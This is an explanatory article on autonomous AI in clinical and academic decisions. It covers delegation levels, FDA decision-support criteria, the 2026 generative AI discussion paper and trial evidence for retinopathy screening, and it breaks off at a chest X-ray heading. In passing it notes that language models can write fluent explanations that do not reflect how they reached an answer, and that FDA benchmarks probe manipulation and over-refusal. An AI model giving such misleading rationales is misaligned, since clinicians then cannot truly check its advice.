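# Autonomous AI decisions in medical treatment and academic assessment: where they are allowed, where they are restricted, and the evidence

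## What it means to delegate a decision to AI

Doctors, insurers, teachers and examiners decide what illness a patient has, how much of a drug to take, whether an insurer pays, and what mark an essay earns. Artificial intelligence (AI) now plays a part in many of these decisions. Usually a professional uses the software's output as advice and makes the decision. Sometimes the output is the decision, and a professional reviews the case afterwards or not at all. Regulators and ethicists treat the two arrangements very differently, although the software can look much the same on a screen.

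At Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American online clinic, AI software from the company K Health advises physicians. A patient with a cough, for example, opens an app and answers about 25 questions in five minutes. The software combines the answers with the patient's medical record, ranks the likely diagnoses, and suggests prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. A physician then talks to the patient by video, decides on a diagnosis and writes the orders. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 such visits from the summer of 2024. Physicians had to scroll down to see the suggestions, and the researchers could not tell how often they did.

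The program IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In a primary care office, an employee with four hours of training photographs the patient's eyes. The program checks the quality of the pictures, then reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. No eye specialist reads the photographs, so the program decides the result. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported a trial with 900 participants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied partly on the trial's results when it authorised IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

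The physician at Cedars-Sinai has clinical decision support, which is software that informs or advises a clinician, who makes the decision. IDx-DR makes an autonomous decision, meaning an AI output that takes effect on a person without a qualified human approving that case first. Autonomy in this sense depends on who signs off and when, much more than on how much the software can do. K Health's program covers coughs, urinary symptoms and toothache and proposes drugs, but the physician makes the decision. IDx-DR is autonomous even though it answers only one yes-or-no question. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that the program identifies people who need a specialist, who then makes the final diagnosis.

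### A ladder of delegation

Engineers were classifying machines by how independently they operate long before AI reached clinics. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely operated undersea equipment. Regulation of self-driving cars now relies on a similar scale. Five levels are enough for medicine and education, and they differ in when a human looks at the case. The examples below are generic.

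| Rung | Medical example | Academic example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A program shows a radiologist the probability that an X-ray contains an abnormality | A detector shows a teacher the percentage of an essay that AI probably wrote |
| Recommendation | A program ranks diagnoses and suggests drugs; the physician chooses | A program proposes a mark; the examiner sets the mark |
| Action after prior review | A program prepares a prescription renewal; a physician approves it before the pharmacy receives it | A program fills in a class's marks; an examiner approves each one before release |
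| Action with retrospective review | A program sends the renewal to the pharmacy; a physician checks a sample later | A program releases the marks; an examiner re-marks a sample later |
| Action with no routine review | A program clears a patient of retinal disease; nobody reads the photographs | A program passes or fails a student on an online test; nobody looks unless the student appeals |

Under prior review, a human checks each AI decision before it takes effect. A decision made without that check is autonomous, even if a human later checks all or a sample of the decisions, which is called retrospective review. In the table's two prescription examples, the same software does the same work, and only the timing of the physician's check differs. The Star's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the medical debate that followed Utah's launch of an AI refill programme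 that year.

How forcefully the software interrupts does not change its place on the ladder. In Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult reads the medical record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician may then continue despite the warning, as *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains, so the tool only recommends.

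Official definitions of "autonomous" differ from the one used here, which causes some confusion. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that describe medical services in the United States. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the association's panel revised in May 2026, calls software assistive if it points out relevant data, augmentative if it computes something new such as a risk score, and autonomous if it draws its own clinical conclusion. It splits autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject the conclusion, so a product can be labeled "autonomous" even if it only makes recommendations. Level II software gives warning of an action and allows a reasonable chance to cancel it. If the physician does nothing, the action goes ahead without anyone's approval, so the decision is autonomous in the sense defined earlier. Level III software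 acts and keeps acting until a physician steps in. For example, an insulin system might adjust doses through the day.

A single label for an AI system's autonomy leaves out important details. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting separately what the machine can do, what the AI may recommend, how much of the work runs without human input, and who can override it and is responsible for the result. Some definitions also include a legal condition. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char reserve the term "autonomous" for systems whose creator assumes medical liability. Under that definition, two identical programs could be classified differently if only one creator assumed liability.

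The human check can also be weaker than it looks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved design problem for software agents that ask a person's permission before consequential steps. A physician who clicks through a long queue of renewals barely reviews them, even though the process formally counts as prior review.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinics. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for manufacturers, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt came. It also states that the bias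 grows when a decision is urgent. The bias can occur even when a tool gives only information and no recommendation. A teacher who sees "AI content: 87%" is still free to decide, but *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* suggests that such a precise-looking number may anchor the teacher's judgement before they read the essay closely.

### Autonomy for one task, escalation for the rest

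A system can be autonomous for one narrow task and pass all other cases to a human, which is called escalation. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* recounts that the European Union has approved ChestLink, a program that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. Radiologists still handle the X-rays that the program does not class as normal. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) gives the example of software that sorts images into positive and negative and shows a health professional only the borderline ones. A level of autonomy therefore means little without a statement of where it applies. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* pairs its levels with a "clinical operating domain", the limits within which the software may work.

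Both systems in the opening examples leave some cases undecided. K Health's program withholds its usual suggestions when the probability that the patient needs an emergency department falls in a middle range, and only advises the physician to consider sending the patient there. Zeltzer and colleagues counted 133 such cases among 639 visits with complete records, about one in five. IDx-DR returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 of 852 trial participants, 10 of whom had the disease. Someone has to follow up on these cases, because a clinic that treated the lack of a result as a negative result would have missed all 10.

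Escalation works only when the software detects that its prediction is uncertain. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may make a confident wrong prediction, instead of stopping, when it encounters a kind of case that was missing from its training data.

### How often the answer is right

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In its trial, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. A patient with a result wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which is its predictive value. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have it. Both predictive values depend on how common the condition is.

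Suppose a program with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% screens 10,000 people for a disease that 8% of them have.

| Result | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refer" | 696 | 828 | 1,524 |
| "All clear" | 104 | 8,372 | 8,476 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,524 people with a "refer" result, 696 have the disease, or about 46%. Of the 8,476 with an "all clear", 8,372 are free of it, or about 99%. More than half of the "refer" results are wrong, even though the test clears 91% of healthy people, because the 9% of healthy people it refers (828 of 9,200) outnumber the 87% of people with the disease it refers (696 of 800). Where the disease is more common, a positive result from the same kind of test is much more likely to be correct. In the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, about 24% of the fully analysed participants had retinopathy, partly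 because the trial had enriched its sample, and 173 of 238 positive results were correct, or 73%.

In screening, a false "all clear" is usually more dangerous than a false "refer". A person with a false alarm worries, loses time, and takes up an appointment, but a specialist then examines the eye and corrects the error. The 104 people with a false "all clear" go home reassured, and nobody looks at their photographs again. The next examination might catch the disease, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule. An "all clear" also covers only the disease that the program tests for. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and 6 of them got no referral.

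If nobody would otherwise have examined these patients, the program has found 696 cases that would have gone unnoticed, and the 104 it missed are no worse off except for the false reassurance. False positives become the more serious errors if a positive result leads directly to treatment instead of an appointment, because 828 healthy people then receive a drug they do not need. Exams have a similar asymmetry, because students have good reason to appeal when a program wrongly fails them but not when it wrongly passes them.

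Developers and regulators also often report the agreement rate, which is how often a human reviewer reaches the same decision as the AI. It measures consistency and does not directly measure what happens to patients. A low rate does not necessarily mean the AI's decisions are worse. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, the physician's decisions matched the program's suggestions on every point in 56.8% of visits. When other physicians graded both sets of decisions, they rated the program's better in 20.8% of cases, the treating physician's better in 11.3%, and the two equal in the rest. However, the graders knew which decisions came from the AI, and K Health paid for the study and employed several of the people who worked on it. A high agreement rate can also mislead, because automation bias alone will raise it if reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own.

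### The case for delegating and the case against

Supporters of delegation argue first from the shortage of clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that screening can prevent most of the vision loss from diabetic retinopathy, but that there are too few ophthalmologists to do it. Korom and colleagues describe a Kenyan primary care system that relies largely on clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and who see many patients with limited diagnostics. AI advice helps such clinicians but still takes up their time. An autonomous result need not, and it can arrive before the patient leaves the building. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) holds that autonomous systems could shorten hospital stays, lower costs and reduce health inequalities if their makers put safety and ethics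 first. Supporters also argue that autonomous systems are more consistent. In earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, the average sensitivity of ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand ranged from 33% to 73%, whereas a program with frozen code applies the same standard to every patient. An examination board with thousands of scripts and too few markers can make much the same case.

Opponents first object that the software lacks information a person may have. The physicians at Cedars-Sinai Connect adapted better than the program when new information came up during the conversation, and a tutor may likewise know why a student's work suddenly got worse. Opponents also worry about accountability. Van Kolfschooten notes that neither patient nor health professional may be able to understand how a system reached its conclusion, which makes it hard to consent to the decision, and presumably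 to contest it. A flawed program can also do more widespread harm than a tired doctor, because it misjudges every similar patient in every clinic that runs it. *Trusted autonomous systems in healthcare*, from King's College London, warns that such errors may be hard to spot. They may also affect some groups more than others. For example, a skin cancer tool may do worse for Black patients if its training images included few of them. The radiology commentary *Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues that medicine needs AI that works with doctors rather than in place of them.

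## How US device law separates advice from decisions

In the United States, a company can sell some software that advises clinicians without asking the FDA first. Software that diagnoses or treats patients by itself is generally a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. Whether a product is a device depends mainly on its intended use, which is the purpose, users and patients for which its maker offers it. If the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, it is a device, even if it is only software.

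In December 2016 Congress narrowed that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded certain decision-support software. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

### The four criteria

The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software escapes device regulation under it only by meeting all four of these criteria:

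1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
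4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

A company that wrote a program to help choose an antibiotic for a urinary tract infection could package the same code in several ways.

| Version | What the user sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable advice | A clinician sees three suitable antibiotics, the guideline that supports them, and the allergies and kidney results the program used | Meets all four criteria, so it is not a device |
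| Bare instruction | A clinician sees one drug and one dose, with no reasons | Fails the fourth criterion, so it is a device |
| Patient service | A patient types in symptoms and learns which drug to take | Fails the third criterion, because the user is not a professional |
| Photo reader | A clinician gets checkable advice, but the program also interprets a photograph of a urine test strip | Fails the first criterion, whatever the clinician can check |

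The exclusion depends on what a program analyses, not only on how autonomous it is. A clinician checks the photo reader's reasons and makes the decision, but the program is still a device because it analyses images. For the same reason, IDx-DR would be a device even if an ophthalmologist reviewed every result.

The fourth criterion is the main one separating advice from decisions. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by describing in plain language the program's purpose, the data it needs, how its logic works and how well it performed in validation. They should also point out relevant information that is missing for the patient in question. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make the criterion harder to meet because they can write a fluent explanation that does not reflect how they reached their answer. In that case, the clinician reviews a plausible rationale instead of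 the real basis. Links to the guideline and to the patient's own results help, because the clinician can check those without trusting the model.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA held that software did not meet the third criterion if it gave a specific output or directive instead of a set of options. This gave makers a reason to display several drugs even when a patient's allergies ruled out all but one.

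In 2026 the FDA relaxed this. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The bare instruction in the table would still not qualify, because it gives no reasons. With reasons added, it could qualify for a patient who can safely take only one drug, but not for a patient with three good choices. The policy is weaker than an exclusion because the software is still legally a device, and the FDA can reverse the policy by revising its guidance, without a vote in Congress.

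The treatment of urgent decisions changed less in substance. In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. In 2026 it moved urgency to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician with no time to spare cannot independently review the software's recommendations. A program that warns of an imminent stroke is a device under both versions.

Automation bias was one of the FDA's reasons in 2022 for excluding specific directives and urgent outputs. The 2026 text still uses the concept, now mostly in relation to independent review. An explanation that clinicians must click to see does little to support that review if they don't open it.

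Guidance cannot change the statute, so the four criteria did not change. Software that analyses images or signals is still a device if it has a medical purpose. The FDA also kept its digital health policies for device software that patients or caregivers use. The distinction between supporting a professional's judgement and replacing or directing it remains, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted when comparing the guidance with the FDA's later ideas on generative AI.

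### Routes to market for software that is a device

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Many Class I devices need no review before sale. For the rest, a company usually takes one of three routes:

- **510(k) clearance.** The company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, called a predicate. It often does so without a new clinical trial.
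- **De Novo classification.** A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate. The FDA evaluates it, creates a category for it and sets conditions for that category. Later products can then use it as their predicate. IDx-DR came to market this way.
- **Premarket approval.** A Class III device must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness on its own evidence, which usually includes clinical trials.

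None of these routes has a separate test for autonomy, but autonomy can affect which route a device needs, because 510(k) clearance requires a device to have the same intended use as its predicate. A company that changes its claim from "helps a clinician diagnose" to "diagnoses" may therefore be unable to rely on its predicate and need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

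Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, fits these categories poorly because the same chatbot might explain a guideline to a nurse and tell a patient to change a dose. On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October.

The paper is not policy or guidance, even in draft form. The FDA says the paper changes no rules, sets no expectations for the evidence companies submit, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it discusses. The paper poses 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026).

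Evaluators traditionally test software by running it on a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. The FDA believes that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI may be too large for this to be practical, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

#### Two axes of risk

The FDA sketches a grid for judging how risky a software function is. One axis is the activity the software performs, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on that axis.

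| Position | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Informs without pointing to an action | A risk score for a future heart attack or stroke |
| Informational, action-directing | Points the user towards a particular action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts while a health care professional supervises | A program prescribes a drug under a physician's supervision |
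| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts without a professional's supervision | A program prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own |

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) sets out the FDA paper's examples, which show why the agency wants both axes. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash only provides information, and an error has limited consequences. Telling a patient whether chest pain needs an emergency department, or how to adjust insulin, also only provides information, but an error could kill. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

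Lenz, a device regulation expert, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which considers how likely and how severe harm is. As software becomes more independent, fewer people can catch its errors, so a wrong output is more likely to do harm. A supervisor can stop a wrong output only by reviewing it before it is acted on, although reviewing it afterward could also be called supervision.

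The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. A more specific or personal output can be more directive, even without words such as "should" or "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make it less directive. A chat may begin with general facts about blood pressure and end with instructions about tablets, so the agency is considering assessing realistic conversations as a whole.

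Some functions might rank higher on the consequences axis because their users, such as patients, cannot check them. Even professionals face this difficulty with software that measures something, processes a signal or interprets a laboratory test. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the FDA would count errors in both directions when software decides whether a patient needs more urgent care. Sending too few people to hospital delays treatment, while sending too many causes anxiety, wastes resources and eventually leads people to ignore the warnings.

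The grid resembles the four statutory criteria but does not replace them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that both take into account whether the user can evaluate an output independently, but that they do not match precisely. The grid works by degrees, whereas the statute sets a cut-off. The grid also applies only once a function counts as a device, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that the FDA gives little help in deciding whether it does. The agency also does not explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

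#### Testing software like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation for generative AI, an idea first reported in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The approach is similar to that of medical schools, which cannot test students on every patient they will meet and instead examine a sample of knowledge and skills, supervise graduates in practice, and reassess them later. The FDA's evaluation would apply to the finished product that users receive, not to the foundation model, the general-purpose AI system on which a company builds its device.

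The first stage is benchmarking, which tests the product without involving it in care. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a company would select those that suit the product's use and risk:

- Three concern safety. Testers check whether the software recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, stays within its intended scope when users try to manipulate it, and admits uncertainty. Refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure.
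- Four concern clinical proficiency: medical knowledge, gathering and analysing information, calculations such as doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, and communication. Testers would look for diagnoses that the software settles on too early and for wording that encourages automation bias.
- Two concern generalisability. The software should give consistent answers when someone rephrases a question or repeats it, and should work for people with different dialects, literacy levels and backgrounds.
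- One concerns agents, which carry out several steps by themselves. Testers would check whether an agent notices when one of its tools has failed, and whether it stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

Companies would set the methods and pass marks in advance, and graders would be independent of both the company and the developer of the foundation model. The FDA contemplates that the grader could be a language model if it met the same independence requirement.

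High benchmark scores may not carry over to a clinic, so there is a second stage, called clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods a company could use, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure. The first is running the software on past patients' data. The second is shadow deployment, in which the software processes live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output. The other three are hiring actors to play patients, having clinicians judge the software's work on real cases, and running a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial. Not every product would need a prospective study.

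Shadow deployment of autonomous software can show what the software would have decided, but not whether patients would have followed its instructions or what would have happened to them. It also cannot measure automation bias, because no clinician sees the output.

Many clinical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. A device that only matches the median clinician would be a step down for a patient who would otherwise see an excellent specialist, but it could greatly help one who would otherwise see nobody.

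#### Monitoring, updates and agents

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring describe three possible forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and checking whether performance worsens as patients, data or the model change.

Supporters of accepting uncertainty before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward can argue that a trial before launch tests only one version of a product that may change within months. But monitoring finds many errors only after they reach patients. Some of those errors would do no harm if a physician checked the advice first, whereas a patient may already have taken a drug that was prescribed autonomously. The case for accepting uncertainty before sale is therefore weakest for the most autonomous products, unless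 the consequences of an error are small or the company starts with few patients. Lenz adds that FDA guidance has long allowed data from after launch to fill some gaps in earlier evidence, but the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

A device may also change when the supplier of its foundation model releases an update, even if the device's maker changes nothing. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes and which ones need its authorisation. One possible tool is a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future modifications and the FDA approves them together with the device. Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify in advance. The FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's developer could describe the model's training data, its known failures and the developer's commitments to announce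 updates. Device makers could refer to the file, but they would still have to prove that their products were safe and effective.

The FDA asks separate questions about AI agents but has no separate framework for them. An agent that schedules appointments or drafts notes may fall outside device law, while one that controls another device or takes a clinically significant action may be covered. The FDA asks how acceptance criteria should reflect the number of linked actions, the agent's use of outside tools and the reduced opportunities for human review. An error in an early step, such as misreading an allergy, can carry through to the prescription and the message to the patient before anyone reviews it.

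### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and commenters gave competing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, supports the two-axis idea but objects to much of its detail.

The Chamber's first complaint is that the boundaries between the categories are unclear. It agrees that a disclaimer does not make an instruction less directive, but says companies need to know what makes an output directive. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because otherwise two companies could classify similar products differently. For example, the antibiotic program's ranked list of three drugs directs clinicians' action if they nearly always choose the first, even though the list looks like information.

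The Chamber also fears that if a slight change of category sharply increases the evidence required, companies will design products to stay just below the boundary instead of reducing risk. It would prefer requirements to rise gradually, and it wants the grid to guide evidence and risk management without becoming a new classification system. Gradual requirements would be fairer but harder to predict, and the Chamber also wants predictability.

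The Chamber opposes any presumption that patient-facing software carries higher risk. It contrasts a tool that collects points for a patient to raise at the next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is sound, but it supports the FDA's concern about the second kind of tool, whose output reaches the patient without a professional reviewing it first.

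The Chamber also criticises the word "competency", arguing that it implies a general, human-like ability. It proposes testing specific tasks instead, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate. Caution is reasonable because a pass on a sample of tasks is weaker evidence of untested skills in software than in a doctor. A doctor's years of training make many of those skills likely, while software can do well on difficult questions and still fail on easier ones. Yet several of the FDA's ten elements are already close to the tasks the Chamber lists, and the agency would choose among them according to intended use. Lenz also doubts that the new vocabulary helps. She argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already perform, and that the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how makers should define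 what a generative device must do.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that health care provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their products, on the grounds that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This position conflicts with plans that rely on clinics for much of the monitoring after launch.

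#### Device or doctor?

A more basic dispute is whether the FDA may regulate software that does a doctor's work, since the agency regulates products, while the states license doctors and control medical practice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. RAPS reported a similar objection at an earlier FDA advisory committee meeting on generative AI, where some members asked whether the agency should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

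The FDA has a strong reply because the statute defines devices partly by their use in diagnosing and treating disease, and software still meets that definition however well it does either. But the comparison with medical training makes the agency's position more awkward, because examining software's clinical judgement, supervising its early practice and periodically reassessing it would start to resemble licensing. The FDA could more easily defend the process as product regulation if it limited the tests to a stated intended use.

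Commenters disagreed about the FDA's existing powers before the paper appeared. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device makers' lobby AdvaMed thought the agency already had sufficient tools for regulating devices before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways. Lenz takes a position between the two, writing that the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes but those for monitoring after sale may require new authority.

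The FDA had not turned the paper into policy by early November 2026. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported on 3 November that the agency planned to develop a policy, and a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. That guidance could take years. According to Covington, the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy one product at a time, and accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

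## Systems that diagnose or adjust treatment without a clinician

Some software already diagnoses patients or changes their treatment before a clinician has approved the case. Regulators authorised these systems under ordinary device rules, and most were on the market well before the FDA began asking how to test generative AI. They include programs that screen for diabetic eye disease, a program that reports normal chest X-rays, one that discharges patients with harmless skin lesions, and insulin pumps that set the dose automatically.

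### Diabetic retinopathy screening

IDx-DR's maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. The program needs two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. An algorithm checks each picture's focus, colour, exposure and field of view within seconds, and the operator retakes any that fail. In the pivotal trial, if three attempts failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eyedrops and had three more attempts. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops.

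A second algorithm detects the signs an eye doctor would look for, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Separate detectors find each type of lesion, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result for the patient. If the program detects more than mild retinopathy, it outputs an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist. If not, it outputs an instruction to rescreen in 12 months. If the photographs never pass the quality check, the patient gets no result and needs a specialist's examination. The FDA's 2018 authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

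Abràmoff and colleagues ran the pivotal trial at ten primary care sites in 2017. Expert photographers took a second set of pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and added a scan that shows swelling. Three readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the program's results. IDx paid for the trial, so an outside contractor held the locked program to prevent the company from altering it. The program missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease, but it detected all 16 participants with the most advanced stage and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their vision. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, ten points more than in the clinics, where novices took the photographs and the comparison was stricter.

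Newer competitors report higher sensitivity, but not always higher specificity. A meta-analysis described in Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025) pooled 17 studies of EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and found 95% sensitivity and 81% specificity. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) covers three studies of AEYE-DS, which needs only one photograph per eye. Sensitivity was 92% to 93%, specificity was 89% to 94%, and more than 99% of patients had usable pictures. Several of the researchers work for the maker of AEYE-DS.

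Independent comparisons have found large differences between products. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of eight systems with European certification on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most advanced disease, compared with 96.4% for first-line human graders. But they also flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy, depending on the system. In the English trials of such software, human graders check every positive result, so false positives waste the graders' time. In an American primary care office, nobody checks the results, and each false positive leads to a specialist referral.

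Getting usable photographs may be a bigger problem for these systems than diagnosing from them. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports that AI cameras in 20 clinics of the Mass General Brigham hospital system in Boston produced a diagnosis in only 72% of just over 4,000 examinations over three years, compared with 96% in the IDx-DR trial. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites three studies in which between 3% and 24% of images were unusable, and another in which the AI rejected 36%. Causes included cataracts and small pupils.

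#### Whether more patients get care

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to receive either an AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment or education and a referral to an eye specialist. All 81 in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group. The FDA had not cleared the system for patients this young.

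Much of that difference comes from having the camera in the room. Families would also have avoided a second trip if a person had read the photograph remotely later, and the researchers call for a trial comparing the AI with that alternative. In the AI group, 16 of the 25 patients with a positive result (64%) then saw a specialist, which the researchers compare with the 22% in the control group. These figures are hard to compare because the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, whereas the control patients had only been told that they were due a check.

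A Tanzanian trial made a fairer comparison, because it counted only people who needed a referral in both groups. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that 35.9% of them attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, against 18.2% after standard screening. The trial covered 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. AI roughly doubled attendance, but almost two-thirds of the AI group still did not see a specialist in that time. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pooled six earlier studies and found a similar ratio, 1.89, though their results varied widely. Four of the six also used other measures to encourage attendance, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone.

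Autonomous screening can also free specialists' time. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, randomised 105 working days at a crowded eye clinic in Bangladesh. On AI days, patients whom the program cleared went home without seeing a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on those days and 1.14 on the others, a rise of 40%. Specialists handled about 1.12 of these visits per hour in both groups, calculated from the trial's totals, so the gain came from the 331 patients whom the program handled alone. The clinic scheduled no more eye treatments per day than before. The trial involved only three specialists, and its lead author founded the company that makes the program.

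#### Uptake and payment

Few American clinics used these systems in the first years after insurers had a billing code for them. Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports on an analysis of records from 62 health care organisations. Clinics billed for AI eye examinations 58 times per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 and 58.6 times in 2023, while the use of remote photography with a human reader nearly tripled. More recent national figures are scarce, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR.

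Payment is part of the explanation. The national rate in 2023 was $40.28 for an AI reading and $29.14 for a physician's interpretation, according to Eyes On Eyecare, but a clinic that uses AI must also buy a camera and connect it to its records. Many of the savings go to patients and their companions rather than to the clinic. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports on a Canadian study that estimated a 52% lower cost per diagnosed case with EyeArt. The direct costs of care fell by only about 4%, and nearly all the other savings came from reductions in patients' and companions' time, travel and lost income.

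### Chest X-rays

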